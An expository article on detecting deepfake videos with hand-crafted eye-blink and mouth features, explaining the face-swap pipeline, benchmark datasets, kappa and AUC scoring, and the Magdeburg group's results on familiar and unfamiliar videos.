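# Eye-Blink, Mouth and Foreground Features for Detecting Deepfake Video: Accuracy, Fusion and Interpretability

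## How deepfake videos are made and how a detector is scored

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has synthesised a face, its movements or the whole scene. *DeepFakes and Beyond* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) traces the word to a Reddit user named "deepfakes", who claimed in late 2017 to have written a program that put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. At first the word meant only swapping one person's face for another's, but it now covers several techniques. People use them for fraud, hoaxes and political disinformation, and sometimes for good causes, such as a health campaign in which the footballer David Beckham speaks about malaria in nine languages (Kraetzer, Siegel and colleagues, 2022, *Process-Driven Modelling of Media Forensic Investigations*).

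Software that tells deepfakes from real videos usually relies on a neural network, which learns what to measure from thousands of labelled examples. In *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* (2021), Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues at the University of Magdeburg chose the measurements themselves, partly because courts expect an expert witness to explain a method. They built one detector for eye blinking, one for the mouth and teeth, and one that compares detail in the face with detail around it. Each detector assumes something about how the forger's software changes a picture.

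### The face-swap pipeline

Many deepfakes come from one fairly simple method, which free programs such as FakeApp, faceswap and DeepFaceLab share. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, describe it. The forger needs a video of one person (the target) and pictures of another (the donor). The program puts the donor's face on the target's head and keeps the target's expression and pose. It treats each frame as follows:

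1. It finds the target's face, places landmarks on the eyes, nose, mouth and outline, uses them to turn and scale the face to a standard position, and crops it.
2. A network called the encoder compresses the crop into a list of numbers, the code.
3. A second network, the donor's decoder, turns the code into a picture of the donor's face with the target's expression.
4. The program warps this picture (scales, rotates and shears it) to fit the target's head in the original frame.
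5. It trims the picture with a mask drawn from the landmarks and smooths the seam. This merging is the blending step.

The swap works because the forger trains one encoder E for everybody and a separate decoder D_i for each person i. For a face x of person i, training adjusts E and D_i to minimize the pixel-by-pixel difference between x and its reconstruction D_i(E(x)). Because all the faces share one encoder, the code it produces comes to hold what varies within any face, such as expression, while each decoder supplies one person's looks. To make the fake, the program encodes the target's face and decodes the result with the donor's decoder: D_donor(E(x_target)).

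The decoder's output is small, typically 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixels in the basic method, and the program often has to stretch it. Li and Lyu (2018) showed in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* that this stretching leaves a mismatch in resolution between the face and its surroundings. Their best network detected the mismatch almost without error in fakes made at 64 × 64 pixels (an AUC, explained below, of 0.999) and less reliably in those made at 128 × 128 (0.932).

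The blink detector mainly targets the encoding and decoding steps. A decoder can draw closed eyes only if its training pictures included some, and portraits on the internet rarely do. Li and Lyu pointed out that a forger can overcome this by adding pictures with closed eyes to the training set. The mouth and foreground detectors both target blending, which Siegel and colleagues expect to remove fine detail from the face, including the teeth, while the rest of the frame stays sharp.

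That last assumption is questionable. Siegel and colleagues define blending as a weighted combination of two or more faces. Their definition comes from research on morphed passport photographs, where the mixing affects the whole face. In the pipeline above, the last step smooths only the edge of the mask, and the teeth lie well inside that edge. Much of the blur on the teeth probably comes from the small decoder and the stretching. If so, the mouth and foreground cues should weaken as generators produce larger faces, even if their blending stays crude.

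### Fakes without a pasted face

Face swapping has changed since 2019. *Why Fake?* (2026) traces its development from encoder–decoder pairs that had to be trained for each person, through models such as SimSwap that can swap faces absent from their training data, to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in stages. According to *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), DeepFaceLab generates only the face area, which is pasted into the original frame, while SimSwap and FaceDancer generate the face and background together. When one network generates both, there is less reason to expect the face to be softer than its surroundings.

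Reenactment keeps the target's identity but drives the face with another person's movements, so the eyelids can move as that person's do. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Celeb-DF++* that this technique generates entire frames. The seam that the foreground detector depends on may therefore not exist.

Lip-syncing fits a person's mouth to a new soundtrack. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains that tools such as Wav2Lip alter mainly the mouth region. The blinks in the video are therefore the real person's own, and only the mouth detector has an obvious target. Other talking-face tools animate a single still picture, so the eyelid movements are synthetic too.

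In fully generated video, a model produces the whole scene from a text prompt, so there is no original frame, warping or blending. Such a video may still contain odd blinks or smeared teeth, but the reasons Siegel and colleagues gave for their measurements do not apply to it.

Surveys often divide the field differently. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) lists face swapping, reenactment, attribute editing and entire face synthesis, much as Tolosana and colleagues did in 2020. Li, Zhu and colleagues left the last two out of their video benchmark, arguing that both work on single images and struggle to stay consistent from frame to frame.

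### Hand-crafted and learned features

A feature is a number that a classifier uses to assign a class. Siegel and colleagues call features hand-crafted when domain experts design them for the task, using their knowledge of how the classes differ. Experts may also reuse features from a related problem, as the Magdeburg group did with foreground measurements from face-morph detection. Hand-crafted features usually form a short list of numbers, each with a meaning, and the classifier needs few training examples. For learned features, the designer chooses only the structure of a network, and training on a large labelled collection determines what the network measures. The resulting numbers rarely have a meaning that a person can state.

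Some surveys use "hand-crafted" loosely enough to include purpose-built networks, such as Li and Lyu's warping detector. Siegel and colleagues object because the designers of such a network devise its architecture but leave the features and their meaning to training. Li and Lyu chose their cue in advance and had a reason for it. They trained without any deepfakes, using 24,442 real face images and making imitation fakes by blurring faces and warping them back into place. But they did not specify which numbers the network should compute from a face. Under the Magdeburg definition, an expert must define the measurement as well as the hypothesis. That seems the right requirement if the aim is to explain a verdict afterwards.

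The definition allows some learning. In the Magdeburg system, a pretrained model from the dlib software library places 68 numbered landmarks on the face in every frame: 0 to 26 along the jaw and eyebrows, 27 to 35 on the nose, 36 to 47 around the eyes (six for each) and 48 to 67 around the mouth. The three detectors calculate 37 features for each video from the positions of these landmarks, excluding those on the nose, and from the pixels in the regions they enclose.

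A decision tree then learns from labelled videos how to classify a video through a sequence of threshold tests on the features. It might first test whether the teeth show fewer than a certain number of distinct points, then whether the eyelids close faster than a certain speed, and so on until it reaches "fake" or "real". Siegel and colleagues used J48, the WEKA toolkit's version of Ross Quinlan's C4.5 algorithm, with its default settings. The algorithm selects the features and thresholds, so the experts decided only what each feature means.

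The 2025 review *Deepfake Media Forensics* similarly contrasts early forensic techniques, which look for explicit flaws such as unnatural lighting, with data-driven ones. It finds that the early techniques often perform poorly on sophisticated fakes.

### The videos

Siegel and colleagues trained and tested on three public collections.

| Collection | Real videos used | Fake videos used | Footage in the full collection | Size of synthetic face (pixels) |
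|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT-DF | 430 | 640 | 43 volunteers reciting set sentences | 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 |
| DFD (subset) | 55 | 55 | 28 actors | 256 × 256 |
| Celeb-DF (subset) | 120 | 120 | Interviews with 59 celebrities | 256 × 256 |

TIMIT-DF is the oldest. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, took an existing set of recordings, ten for each volunteer, and picked 16 pairs of people who looked alike. They swapped the faces in both directions at two quality levels, which gives 32 people × 10 videos × 2 levels = 640 fakes. The better version took about twelve hours of training per model instead of four. It was also harder to catch. Their best detector, which fed 129 standard measures of image quality to a classifier, had an equal error rate of 3.33% on the low-quality fakes and 8.97% on the others. (The equal error rate is the error at the setting where a detector wrongly accepts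 and wrongly rejects equally often.)

DFD, short for DeepFakeDetection, comes from Google and its sister company Jigsaw and contains 363 real and 3,068 fake videos. For lack of time, Siegel and colleagues used only 55 of each, picked by hand to show a single person speaking towards the camera. Celeb-DF has 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes. To remove the faults of earlier collections, its makers enlarged the synthetic face, matched its colours to the target's skin, improved the mask and reduced flicker.

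All the footage the Magdeburg group used is easy for a detector to analyze because the faces are well lit and the eyes and mouth are clearly visible. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that harder footage would need more preparation before their measurements could work.

### The scores

Suppose that a detector examines 60 fake and 40 real videos, with these invented results:

| | Called fake | Called real | Total |
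|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Real videos | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector labels fake, here 54/60 or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of real videos that it labels real, here 24/40 or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all videos that it labels correctly, here (54 + 24)/100 or 78%.

Accuracy can mislead when the classes differ in size. A program that called every video fake would score 60% on this collection without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement with the truth, p_o, with the agreement p_e that chance would produce if the detector gave out the same number of "fake" and "real" verdicts at random:

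κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the detector labels 70% of the videos "fake" and 60% are fake, so the label and the truth would both be "fake" by chance in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of cases. Both would be "real" in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore p_e = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and κ = (0.78 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.52. The program that labels every video "fake" has a kappa of 0.

Kraetzer and colleagues prefer kappa to accuracy because most public collections contain more fakes than real videos. They would want a kappa of at least 0.4 in academic research and well above 0.95 in forensic casework. The DFD and Celeb-DF subsets contain equal numbers of real and fake videos, so kappa there is twice the accuracy minus one. Kappa adds information beyond accuracy only on TIMIT-DF, where 60% of the videos are fake.

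AUC applies to detectors that return a graded score instead of a plain verdict. It is the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real video, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes at the threshold its users choose. Siegel and colleagues calculated AUC only for combinations of their detectors.

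### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar videos

A detector's task is easier when it is tested on videos from the collection it was trained on. The test videos are new to it, but they share the training videos' forgery software, cameras, lighting and compression, and a classifier can use any of these to tell real from fake. Li, Yang and colleagues warned in 2019 that high scores on the early collections might mean little for the deepfakes that circulate online.

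Later measurements support them. In their 2025 benchmark, Li and colleagues trained eight neural detectors on the face swaps in Celeb-DF and tested them on 21 other deepfake methods. They used the same real footage throughout, so only the forging method changed. The average AUC was 0.72. It ranged from 0.91 for one reenactment tool to 0.46 for the talking-face tool SadTalker, which is slightly worse than guessing.

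The same person can also appear in both the training and test sets, and the classifier may then benefit from having processed that face before. Korshunov and Marcel kept all clips of each person in the same set. Siegel and colleagues describe their training and test subsets as disjoint but don't mention separating them by person. Their published rates for TIMIT-DF correspond to whole numbers out of all 430 real and all 640 fake videos, which suggests they used cross-validation, which trains on most of a collection, tests on the rest and rotates until every video has been tested. Because there are ten clips of each volunteer in the same setting, some faces likely appeared in both training and test sets.

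Three collections give nine pairings of training and test data, and Siegel and colleagues ran them all. They call the same-collection tests "very naive". Four pairings, which leave out the small DFD subset, carry most of the argument about their detectors:

| Pairing | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy from calling every video fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | TIMIT-DF | TIMIT-DF | 59.8% |
| S9 | Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 50% |
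| S3 | TIMIT-DF | Celeb-DF | 50% |
| S7 | Celeb-DF | TIMIT-DF | 59.8% |

S3 and S7 are the cross-dataset tests. S3 is closer to what an investigator faces because it tests a detector trained on older fakes on newer ones. Their accuracies are not directly comparable, because 60% would be unimpressive in S7 but ten points better than guessing in S3. Even in S3 that would be a modest result, since with only 240 test videos, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

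## Eye blinking: from missing blinks to imitated ones

Blinking was one of the first cues researchers tried for detecting deepfakes, because people in early fakes hardly blinked. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) attributes this to the pictures on which forgers trained their software. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The paper estimates that a random photograph has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. The share is much lower among pictures people choose to post online, so the decoder had hardly any closed eyes to learn from.

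### Finding the missing blinks

Li and colleagues' detector classifies each eye as open or closed in every frame. It first locates the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes are level, and cuts out a rectangle around each eye. A convolutional network, a type commonly used to recognize images, turns each cut-out into a list of features. A recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, combines these features over time, and a final layer gives the probability that the eye is closed. The memory helps when a single frame is ambiguous, since an eye that looks half shut is probably open if no closing movement came before it.

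Li and colleagues used 2,425 still pictures of open and closed eyes and 40 downloaded videos for training, and kept another ten videos for testing. Each video was about 30 seconds long, and they labelled the eyes in every frame. In the test, the recurrent network had an AUC of 0.99, the probability that a random closed eye gets a higher score than a random open one. The convolutional network alone reached 0.98, and the eye aspect ratio, a simple measurement calculated from facial landmarks, reached 0.79. Li and colleagues attributed this lower score to the landmarks, which software often misplaces.

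These scores measure how well the network recognizes closed eyes, not how well it detects deepfakes. Li and colleagues made 49 fake videos and called the results on them promising, but their 2018 preprint does not report how many fakes the method caught or how many real videos it wrongly flagged. They illustrate the method with one pair of clips, in which the real person blinks within six seconds and the fake does not. They do not specify how long a video must go without a blink before it counts as fake.

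Li and colleagues did not expect the cue to last, because a skilled forger could produce realistic blinks with better models, more training data or later editing. They suggested that detectors should also examine how people blink, since blinks that are too fast or too frequent could reveal a fake.

### Comparing blinks with a human norm

Jung, Kim and Kim took up that suggestion in *DeepVision* (2020). According to *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features*, their program finds the face, follows the eyes with an eye tracker and marks them as open or closed in each frame. It then calculates how often the person blinks, how long each blink lasts and the time between blinks, and treats a pattern that would be odd for a human as evidence of forgery.

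Blink rate is hard to use for detection because human blinking varies so much. Siegel and colleagues cite a rate of 10 to 15 blinks a minute, below the 17 that Li and colleagues gave for a person at rest. Li and colleagues also gave rates of 26 a minute in conversation and 4.5 while reading (they printed the last figure as "per second", evidently a slip). They remarked that politicians on camera are often reading, so a genuine speech could contain less than a fifth as many blinks per minute as a genuine interview. Age, gender, tiredness and the time of day also affect blinking. A normal range wide enough to include all these people will also include many fakes that blink now and then.

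Siegel and colleagues could not say whether DeepVision or their own detector was more accurate, because the two groups had tested on entirely different videos.

### Thirteen measurements of the eyelids

The Magdeburg blink detector measures the number and length of blinks much as DeepVision does, and adds the speed of the eyelids. It starts with the smallest upright box that contains the six landmarks of an eye, and divides the height of the box by its width:

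aspect ratio = (y_max − y_min) / (x_max − x_min)

An eye 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels high has an aspect ratio of 0.3, and the ratio falls towards 0 as the eye closes.

The detector needs a threshold to decide whether an eye is open. Siegel and colleagues divided the range of aspect ratios in the training videos into thirds, then used the most frequent value in the lowest third to represent "closed" and the most frequent value in the highest third to represent "open". Each frame gets the label of the nearer value. If the two values were 0.1 and 0.3, for example, every ratio below 0.2 would count as closed. The group chose this method because eyes differ in shape and expressions such as a smile narrow them. But the two values come from the whole training collection and do not adjust to the person in the video, so the detector may treat someone with narrow eyes as having them shut for much of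 the time.

The detector then calculates 13 features for the whole video:

| Feature | What it measures | What Siegel and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest difference in aspect ratio between the two eyes | Close to 0 in real videos, unless the person winks |
| 2–4 | Left eyelid: fastest movement in either direction, fastest opening, fastest closing | Unnatural speeds in fakes, or an unnatural relation between opening and closing |
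| 5–7 | The same for the right eyelid | The same |
| 8 | "Noise": how often an eye changes state implausibly quickly | More often in fakes |
| 9 | Share of the time with open eyes | About 0.9 in real videos |
| 10–11 | Shortest and longest time with open eyes | Longer than the matching times with closed eyes in real videos |
| 12–13 | Shortest and longest time with closed eyes | Shorter than the matching times with open eyes in real videos |

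The figure of 0.9 agrees with the norms they cite. At ten to fifteen blinks a minute, each lasting 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the eyes are closed for three to six seconds a minute and open 90% to 95% of the time. Siegel and colleagues also expected blending to lower the average aspect ratio in fakes, but none of the 13 features records an average.

The detector calculates eyelid speed at a given frame by subtracting the previous frame's aspect ratio from the following frame's and multiplying the result by the frame rate. If the ratio drops by 0.1 between those two frames in a video with 25 frames a second, the speed is −2.5. Multiplying by the frame rate is meant to make videos with different frame rates comparable.

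Siegel and colleagues give two different limits for the noise feature. In the text, a state counts as noise if it lasts no more than 0.05 seconds, half the length of the shortest human blink. In their table of features, the limit is 0.08 seconds. At 25 frames a second, each frame lasts 0.04 seconds, so the lower limit covers only single-frame states, while the higher limit also includes states of two frames. A genuine blink of 0.1 seconds may keep the eye below the threshold for no more than two frames, so the higher limit could count it as noise. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which limit the software used.

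### Results on familiar and unfamiliar videos

The table gives the results for the four main pairings of training and test data. The whole-number counts are calculated from the published rates. The last column is the true positive rate divided by the share of real videos that the detector labelled fake. This ratio is the factor by which a "fake" verdict should multiply the odds that a video is fake, so a value of 1 would mean the verdict does not change the odds.

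| Pairing | Fakes called fake | Real videos called real | Accuracy | Kappa | A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (TIMIT-DF only) | 90.94% (582 of 640) | 70.47% (303 of 430) | 82.7% | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| S9 (Celeb-DF only) | 75.00% (90 of 120) | 63.33% (76 of 120) | 69.2% | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| S3 (TIMIT-DF, then Celeb-DF) | 75.00% (90 of 120) | 33.33% (40 of 120) | 54.2% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
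| S7 (Celeb-DF, then TIMIT-DF) | 99.53% (637 of 640) | 6.05% (26 of 430) | 62.0% | 0.07 | 1.06 |

Siegel and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.15% for S1, but their own rates and kappa both imply 82.7%. For S3 and S7, their summary table lists accuracies of 57.50% and 62.06%, slightly higher than the figures in their text, which match the published rates. The table's figure for S3 would be just outside the margin of error around guessing, while the text's figure is within it.

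Even on familiar videos, the detector labelled 30% of the real ones in TIMIT-DF and 37% of those in Celeb-DF as fake. On unfamiliar videos it was close to useless. The S7 result shows why a true positive rate is not enough on its own. The detector caught all but three of the 640 fakes, but it also called 404 of the 430 real videos fake. Its "real" verdicts were usually right (26 out of 29), but an investigator would rarely get one, because it gave that verdict for only 29 of the 1,070 videos.

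The detector also performed poorly on the smaller DFD collection. When Siegel and colleagues trained and tested it on DFD, it classified 59% of the 110 videos correctly, barely better than guessing. When they trained it on TIMIT-DF and tested it on DFD, its accuracy was exactly 50%.

Siegel and colleagues attribute the collapse in S3 and S7 to the eyelid speeds, the features on which the decision trees mainly relied, because their ranges and thresholds differed between the two collections. Clip length may also have contributed. The TIMIT-DF videos last three to five seconds on average, and the Celeb-DF videos 13 to 15. Most of the 13 features are extremes, such as the fastest closing or the longest time with open eyes, and extremes tend to grow as a video gets longer. A threshold learned from 14-second clips could therefore put most 4-second clips on the same side, whether they are real or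 fake. Siegel and colleagues did not test this by shortening the longer videos.

### A better measurement, and what it found

In 2022 the same group built two new blink detectors. For the first, Kraetzer and colleagues replaced the upright box with the eye aspect ratio, the measurement that had scored 0.79 in the 2018 comparison. It uses the distances between the six landmarks of an eye, where p1 and p4 are the corners, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie below them on the lower lid:

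EAR = (‖p2 − p6‖ + ‖p3 − p5‖) / (2‖p1 − p4‖)

The eye that is 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels high still scores about 0.3. The newer formula has an advantage when the head tilts. The landmarks of a closed eye lie almost on a line. If that line slopes by 15 degrees, the upright box around it has a height-to-width ratio of tan 15°, or about 0.27, so the closed eye scores nearly as high as the open one. The newer formula measures distances along lines that turn with the head, so its result stays near 0.

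Kraetzer and colleagues calculated the ratio for each eye in every frame, along with its change from the frame before, which gave four curves per video. They calculated each curve's mean and standard deviation, then drew seven horizontal lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. They counted how often the curve crossed these lines, measured areas under the curve, and estimated how lopsided the distribution of values was. This produced 30 features per curve and 120 in all. Each feature has a definition, but would be harder to explain to a lay audience than eyelid speed.

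The second detector calculates the same 120 expert-defined features from a different signal. This signal is the probability that each eye is closed, as estimated by the recurrent network that Li and colleagues published in 2018.

Kraetzer and colleagues tried five standard classifiers on 590 real and 590 fake videos from Celeb-DF and kept the best for each detector. In cross-validation, kappa was 0.37 for the landmark version and 0.33 for the network version. They then tested both on other Celeb-DF videos and on TIMIT-DF:

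| Detector | Kappa in cross-validation on Celeb-DF | Kappa on other Celeb-DF videos | Kappa on TIMIT-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (eye aspect ratio) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent network | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The TIMIT-DF scores are much better than the 0.07 scored by the 2021 detector in S7, which was also trained on Celeb-DF. The network version was worse at detecting fakes on TIMIT-DF than the landmark version, although the network had recognized closed eyes far more reliably in the 2018 test.

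Part of the drop to near-zero scores on Celeb-DF comes from the make-up of the test set. It contained 5,049 fakes and only 300 real videos, and kappa falls when one class is so dominant. If the landmark version had kept the 68% accuracy implied by its cross-validation score, for fakes and real videos alike, its kappa on this test set would still have dropped from 0.37 to about 0.11. The remaining fall, from 0.11 to 0.02, suggests that the detector also got worse. Adding both detectors to the three older ones also made the group's combined predictions less accurate.

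To find the cause, Kraetzer and colleagues plotted the blink curve of a fake next to that of the video it was made from. For the Celeb-DF pair, the two curves were almost identical, whether they came from landmarks or from the network. For TIMIT-DF, the curves clearly differed, although the higher-quality fake came closer to the real blink. A few plotted examples cannot show how common such close matches are, but they fit the test results and the way a face swap works.

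### How a face swap inherits blinks

A face swap keeps the target's expression in every frame, so a half-closed eye in the original can become a half-closed eye in the fake. Over a whole video, this copies the number and length of the target's blinks and the pauses between them, so the fake has a real person's blink pattern without anyone having to model blinking.

Video of the donor includes frames with closed eyes, which selected photographs lack. One minute of video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, and at the resting blink rate, roughly 100 of them show eyes that are closed or moving. Celeb-DF draws on interviews, which contain plenty of such frames.

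TIMIT-DF also comes from video, so training pictures cannot be the only reason its blinks are unnatural. The better match in its higher-quality fakes suggests that resolution or training time matters. Kraetzer and colleagues left open whether the flaw is specific to an early generation of deepfakes or to one method of making them.

A detector that compares blink counts and durations with a human norm fails on inherited blinks. One that measures how the eyelids move has a better chance, because the decoder may still draw the movement badly. In *Using cascade CNN-LSTM-FCNs to identify AI-altered video*, Saealal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) took this approach with two neural networks. The first estimated how closed each eye was in every frame, and the second labelled 4.5-second stretches of those estimates real or fake. They used 200 real videos and 251 fakes from five forging tools, drawn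 mainly from the FaceForensics++ collection. The best version was 90.8% accurate. Accuracy by tool ranged from 95.6% on DeepFakeDetection videos to 86.8% on NeuralTextures videos.

That is far above the Magdeburg results, but the test was easier. Saealal and colleagues cut the 451 videos into 3,484 segments and split these randomly between training and testing, so segments of the same video almost certainly ended up on both sides. They also tried more than forty combinations of network and settings and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which favours lucky results. Their error analysis is more informative than the accuracy figure, because it shows that most mistakes occurred where the eye movements in the fake closely resembled those in the source video, as expected if fakes inherit their blinks from the source.

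### How long a video has to be

Every blink detector needs a clip long enough to contain a blink. In *Pros and cons of comparing and combining*, Siegel, Seidlitz and colleagues (2023) measured how the length of a video affects the result so that users could set a minimum. They also combined hand-crafted and neural components that analyze the same blinks, aiming to make the verdict easier to explain.

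A simple calculation shows why a minimum is necessary. If a person blinks r times a minute and is equally likely to blink at any moment, the probability of seeing no blinks in t seconds is e^(−rt/60). At 12 blinks a minute, a 4-second clip, typical of TIMIT-DF, has a probability of e^(−0.8), or 45%. A 14-second clip, typical of Celeb-DF, has a probability of e^(−2.8), or 6%. The other rates in the table are the ones Li and colleagues gave for reading, rest and conversation.

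| Blinks a minute | No blink in 4 seconds | No blink in 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (reading) | 74% | 35% |
| 12 | 45% | 6% |
| 17 (at rest) | 32% | 2% |
| 26 (in conversation) | 18% | 0.2% |

Real blinks are probably more evenly spaced than the random model assumes, which makes long gaps rarer. If a person blinked exactly every five seconds, a 4-second clip would miss the blink 20% of the time and a 14-second clip never would. But a program that treated every clip without a blink as fake would still mislabel many short, real clips. To keep that error below 5% under the random model, it would need 15 seconds of video for someone who blinks 12 times a minute and 40 seconds for someone reading aloud.

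A clip without a blink is also a problem for the Magdeburg features. The detector still calculates a fastest opening and a fastest closing, but these come from squints, changes of gaze and misplaced landmarks. Saealal and colleagues chose 4.5-second stretches so that each would normally include at least one blink. Under the random model, 41% of such stretches contain no blink at a rate of 12 blinks a minute, and 28% at a rate of 17.

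### Generators that model blinking

Software that animates a single photograph has no source video to copy blinks from, so it has to generate them. Flaws in these generated blinks could help detectors, but developers treat unnatural blinking as a defect to remove. *MoDiT* (Wang and Xu, 2025) lists it among the three main faults of existing systems that animate a portrait to match recorded speech.

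To address this, Wang and Xu gave MoDiT a separate module for blinks. It sets how far the eyes are closed in each frame, whereas a simpler system might switch them between open and shut, making the eyelids move impossibly fast. Wang and Xu trained the module beforehand on footage cropped to the eyes. When they replaced the graded signal with an on-off one, the transitions looked less natural. They also found that MoDiT's eyelids travelled further in a blink than those of the older SadTalker. They did not report how often the generated faces blink or how long the blinks last, so their results do not show whether MoDiT's videos would pass a detector that checks blink rate and duration.

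In *REALM*, Li, Cao and Zhang (2026) describe a system that generates a listener's next facial expressions from the speaker's voice and the listener's recent movements. They also transferred these expressions to a humanoid robot called Ameca. Blinks are hard to generate because the speaker's voice does not determine when the listener blinks, so a model trained to minimize its average error tends to smooth them away.

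REALM deals with this in two stages. The first predicts the general movement of the head and face, and the second adds random variation to the expression only. Li, Cao and Zhang measured how much the frame-to-frame changes in expression differed from those of real listeners. The difference was about 12.5 without the second stage and 3.9 with the full system. They evaluated the movements of a three-dimensional face model, so a forger would still need other software to turn them into convincing video.

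The second stage is trained against another network, which examines the generated expressions and the changes between frames and learns to distinguish them from recordings of real people. The training also adjusts the generator to make them harder to distinguish. Six of the 13 Magdeburg detection features depend on eyelid speed, which is one of the changes between frames, so the training pushes it towards human values.

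## The mouth: teeth, lip movement and speech

A blink is a simple movement, and a face swap can copy it from the original video. An open mouth is harder to fake because the generator has to draw the teeth, which are small and full of sharp edges, and match the lips to the sound if the video has any. Researchers have built detectors that exploit both difficulties.

### Why fake teeth lack detail

*Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations* (Matern, Riess and Stamminger, 2019) describes visible flaws in deepfakes then circulating on social media. Reflections in the eyes were missing or looked like a white blob, and the teeth often merged into a single white shape. Matern and colleagues attributed this to missing geometry, meaning that the software often had no model of the individual teeth.

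Siegel and colleagues blame blending, the weighted mixing of faces. If a tooth has a brightness of 200 and the dark gap beside it 80, the difference is 120. Averaging this face with another that has a tooth where the gap is raises the gap's brightness to (80 + 200)/2 = 140 and reduces the difference to 60. Smoothing has a similar effect because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A program that detects sharp corners and edges will then find fewer of them.

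The blur could also come from enlarging a small synthetic face. *Deepfake Detection Using Biological Features* (Patil, Kale and colleagues, 2023) describes such faces as hazy. If the mouth takes up a third of the width of a 64-pixel face, it is about 21 pixels wide. With eight teeth showing, each tooth is less than three pixels wide, which leaves almost no pixels for the gaps between them. In a face of 256 × 256 pixels, each tooth would be about eleven pixels wide.

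All three explanations predict a lack of detail, so a detector that counts details cannot tell which one is right.

Matern and colleagues tested the cue on still frames from seven YouTube videos that showed originals and fakes side by side. They used 16 scenes for training and four others for testing. Their program divides the pixels inside the mouth into bright and dark groups and treats the bright ones as teeth. It then applies 16 small filters that respond to patterns such as edges and spots, and summarizes the responses in nine numbers.

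On 342 fake and 367 real frames, the teeth alone gave an AUC of only 0.625, compared with 0.820 for the eyes and 0.851 for the two together. On a second collection, after retraining, the teeth reached 0.727, but the same filters reached 0.815 when applied to the whole face, so those fakes probably also differed from the real pictures in general texture. Matern and colleagues expected such visible flaws to fade as generators improved.

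### Sixteen measurements of the mouth

Siegel and colleagues collect measurements over a whole video. In each frame, their detector marks out three regions:

- The outer region is the whole mouth including the lips (landmarks 48 to 59).
- The inner region is the opening between the lips (landmarks 60 to 67).
- The teeth region consists of the pixels in the outer region that appear to show teeth.

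The mouth counts as open if the inner region has more than 21.1% as many pixels as the outer region. An open mouth counts as showing teeth if the teeth region has more than 11.5% as many pixels as the outer region. Each frame is therefore classed as closed, open without visible teeth, or open with visible teeth. When the mouth is only just open, the teeth must fill about half of the opening to count as visible.

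Siegel and colleagues derived both thresholds from training videos. They used ratios because scaling every mouth to a standard size would have distorted the shapes lips form for different sounds.

In the frames with an open mouth, the detector counts four kinds of detail:

- **FAST keypoints** are corner-like points, which the FAST algorithm finds by comparing a pixel with a ring of pixels around it.
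- **SIFT keypoints** are distinctive spots that stand out at several levels of blur.
- **Sobel edge pixels** are places where the brightness changes sharply from one side to the other.
- **Closed regions** are areas with an unbroken outline, such as a single sharp tooth might form.

The detector divides these counts by the number of pixels in the teeth region. It also measures how fast the height and width of the mouth change, which gives 16 features in all:

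| Feature | What it measures | What Siegel and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Height of the mouth: fastest change in either direction, fastest opening, fastest closing | Above a natural maximum in fakes |
| 4–6 | The same for the width | The same |
| 7 | Share of the time open without visible teeth | Higher in fakes, because blurred teeth escape notice |
| 8–11 | Highest count of closed regions, FAST keypoints, SIFT keypoints and Sobel edge pixels in any frame without visible teeth | Lower in fakes because of blur, or higher if the frame does contain teeth |
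| 12 | Share of the time open with visible teeth | Lower in fakes |
| 13–16 | Lowest count of the same four details in any frame with visible teeth | Lower in fakes |

The expectation for features 8 to 11 is weak. It allows fakes to score either lower or higher than real videos, so almost any threshold the decision tree learned would be consistent with it.

### Results for the mouth detector

The whole-number counts below are again calculated from the published rates.

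| Pairing | Fakes called fake | Real videos called real | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (TIMIT-DF only) | 97.81% (626 of 640) | 88.84% (382 of 430) | 94.21% | 0.878 |
| S9 (Celeb-DF only) | 97.50% (117 of 120) | 91.67% (110 of 120) | 94.58% | 0.892 |
| S3 (TIMIT-DF, then Celeb-DF) | 72.50% (87 of 120) | 40.83% (49 of 120) | 56.67% | 0.133 |
| S7 (Celeb-DF, then TIMIT-DF) | 71.09% (455 of 640) | 63.02% (271 of 430) | 67.85% | 0.338 |

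The mouth detector is by far the best of the three Magdeburg detectors on videos like those used in training, and it has the most influence on the result when the group combines them. Its decision trees used the measurements of detail, except the Sobel counts, and did not use the speed of the mouth. As Siegel and colleagues had expected, teeth were visible for less time in fakes.

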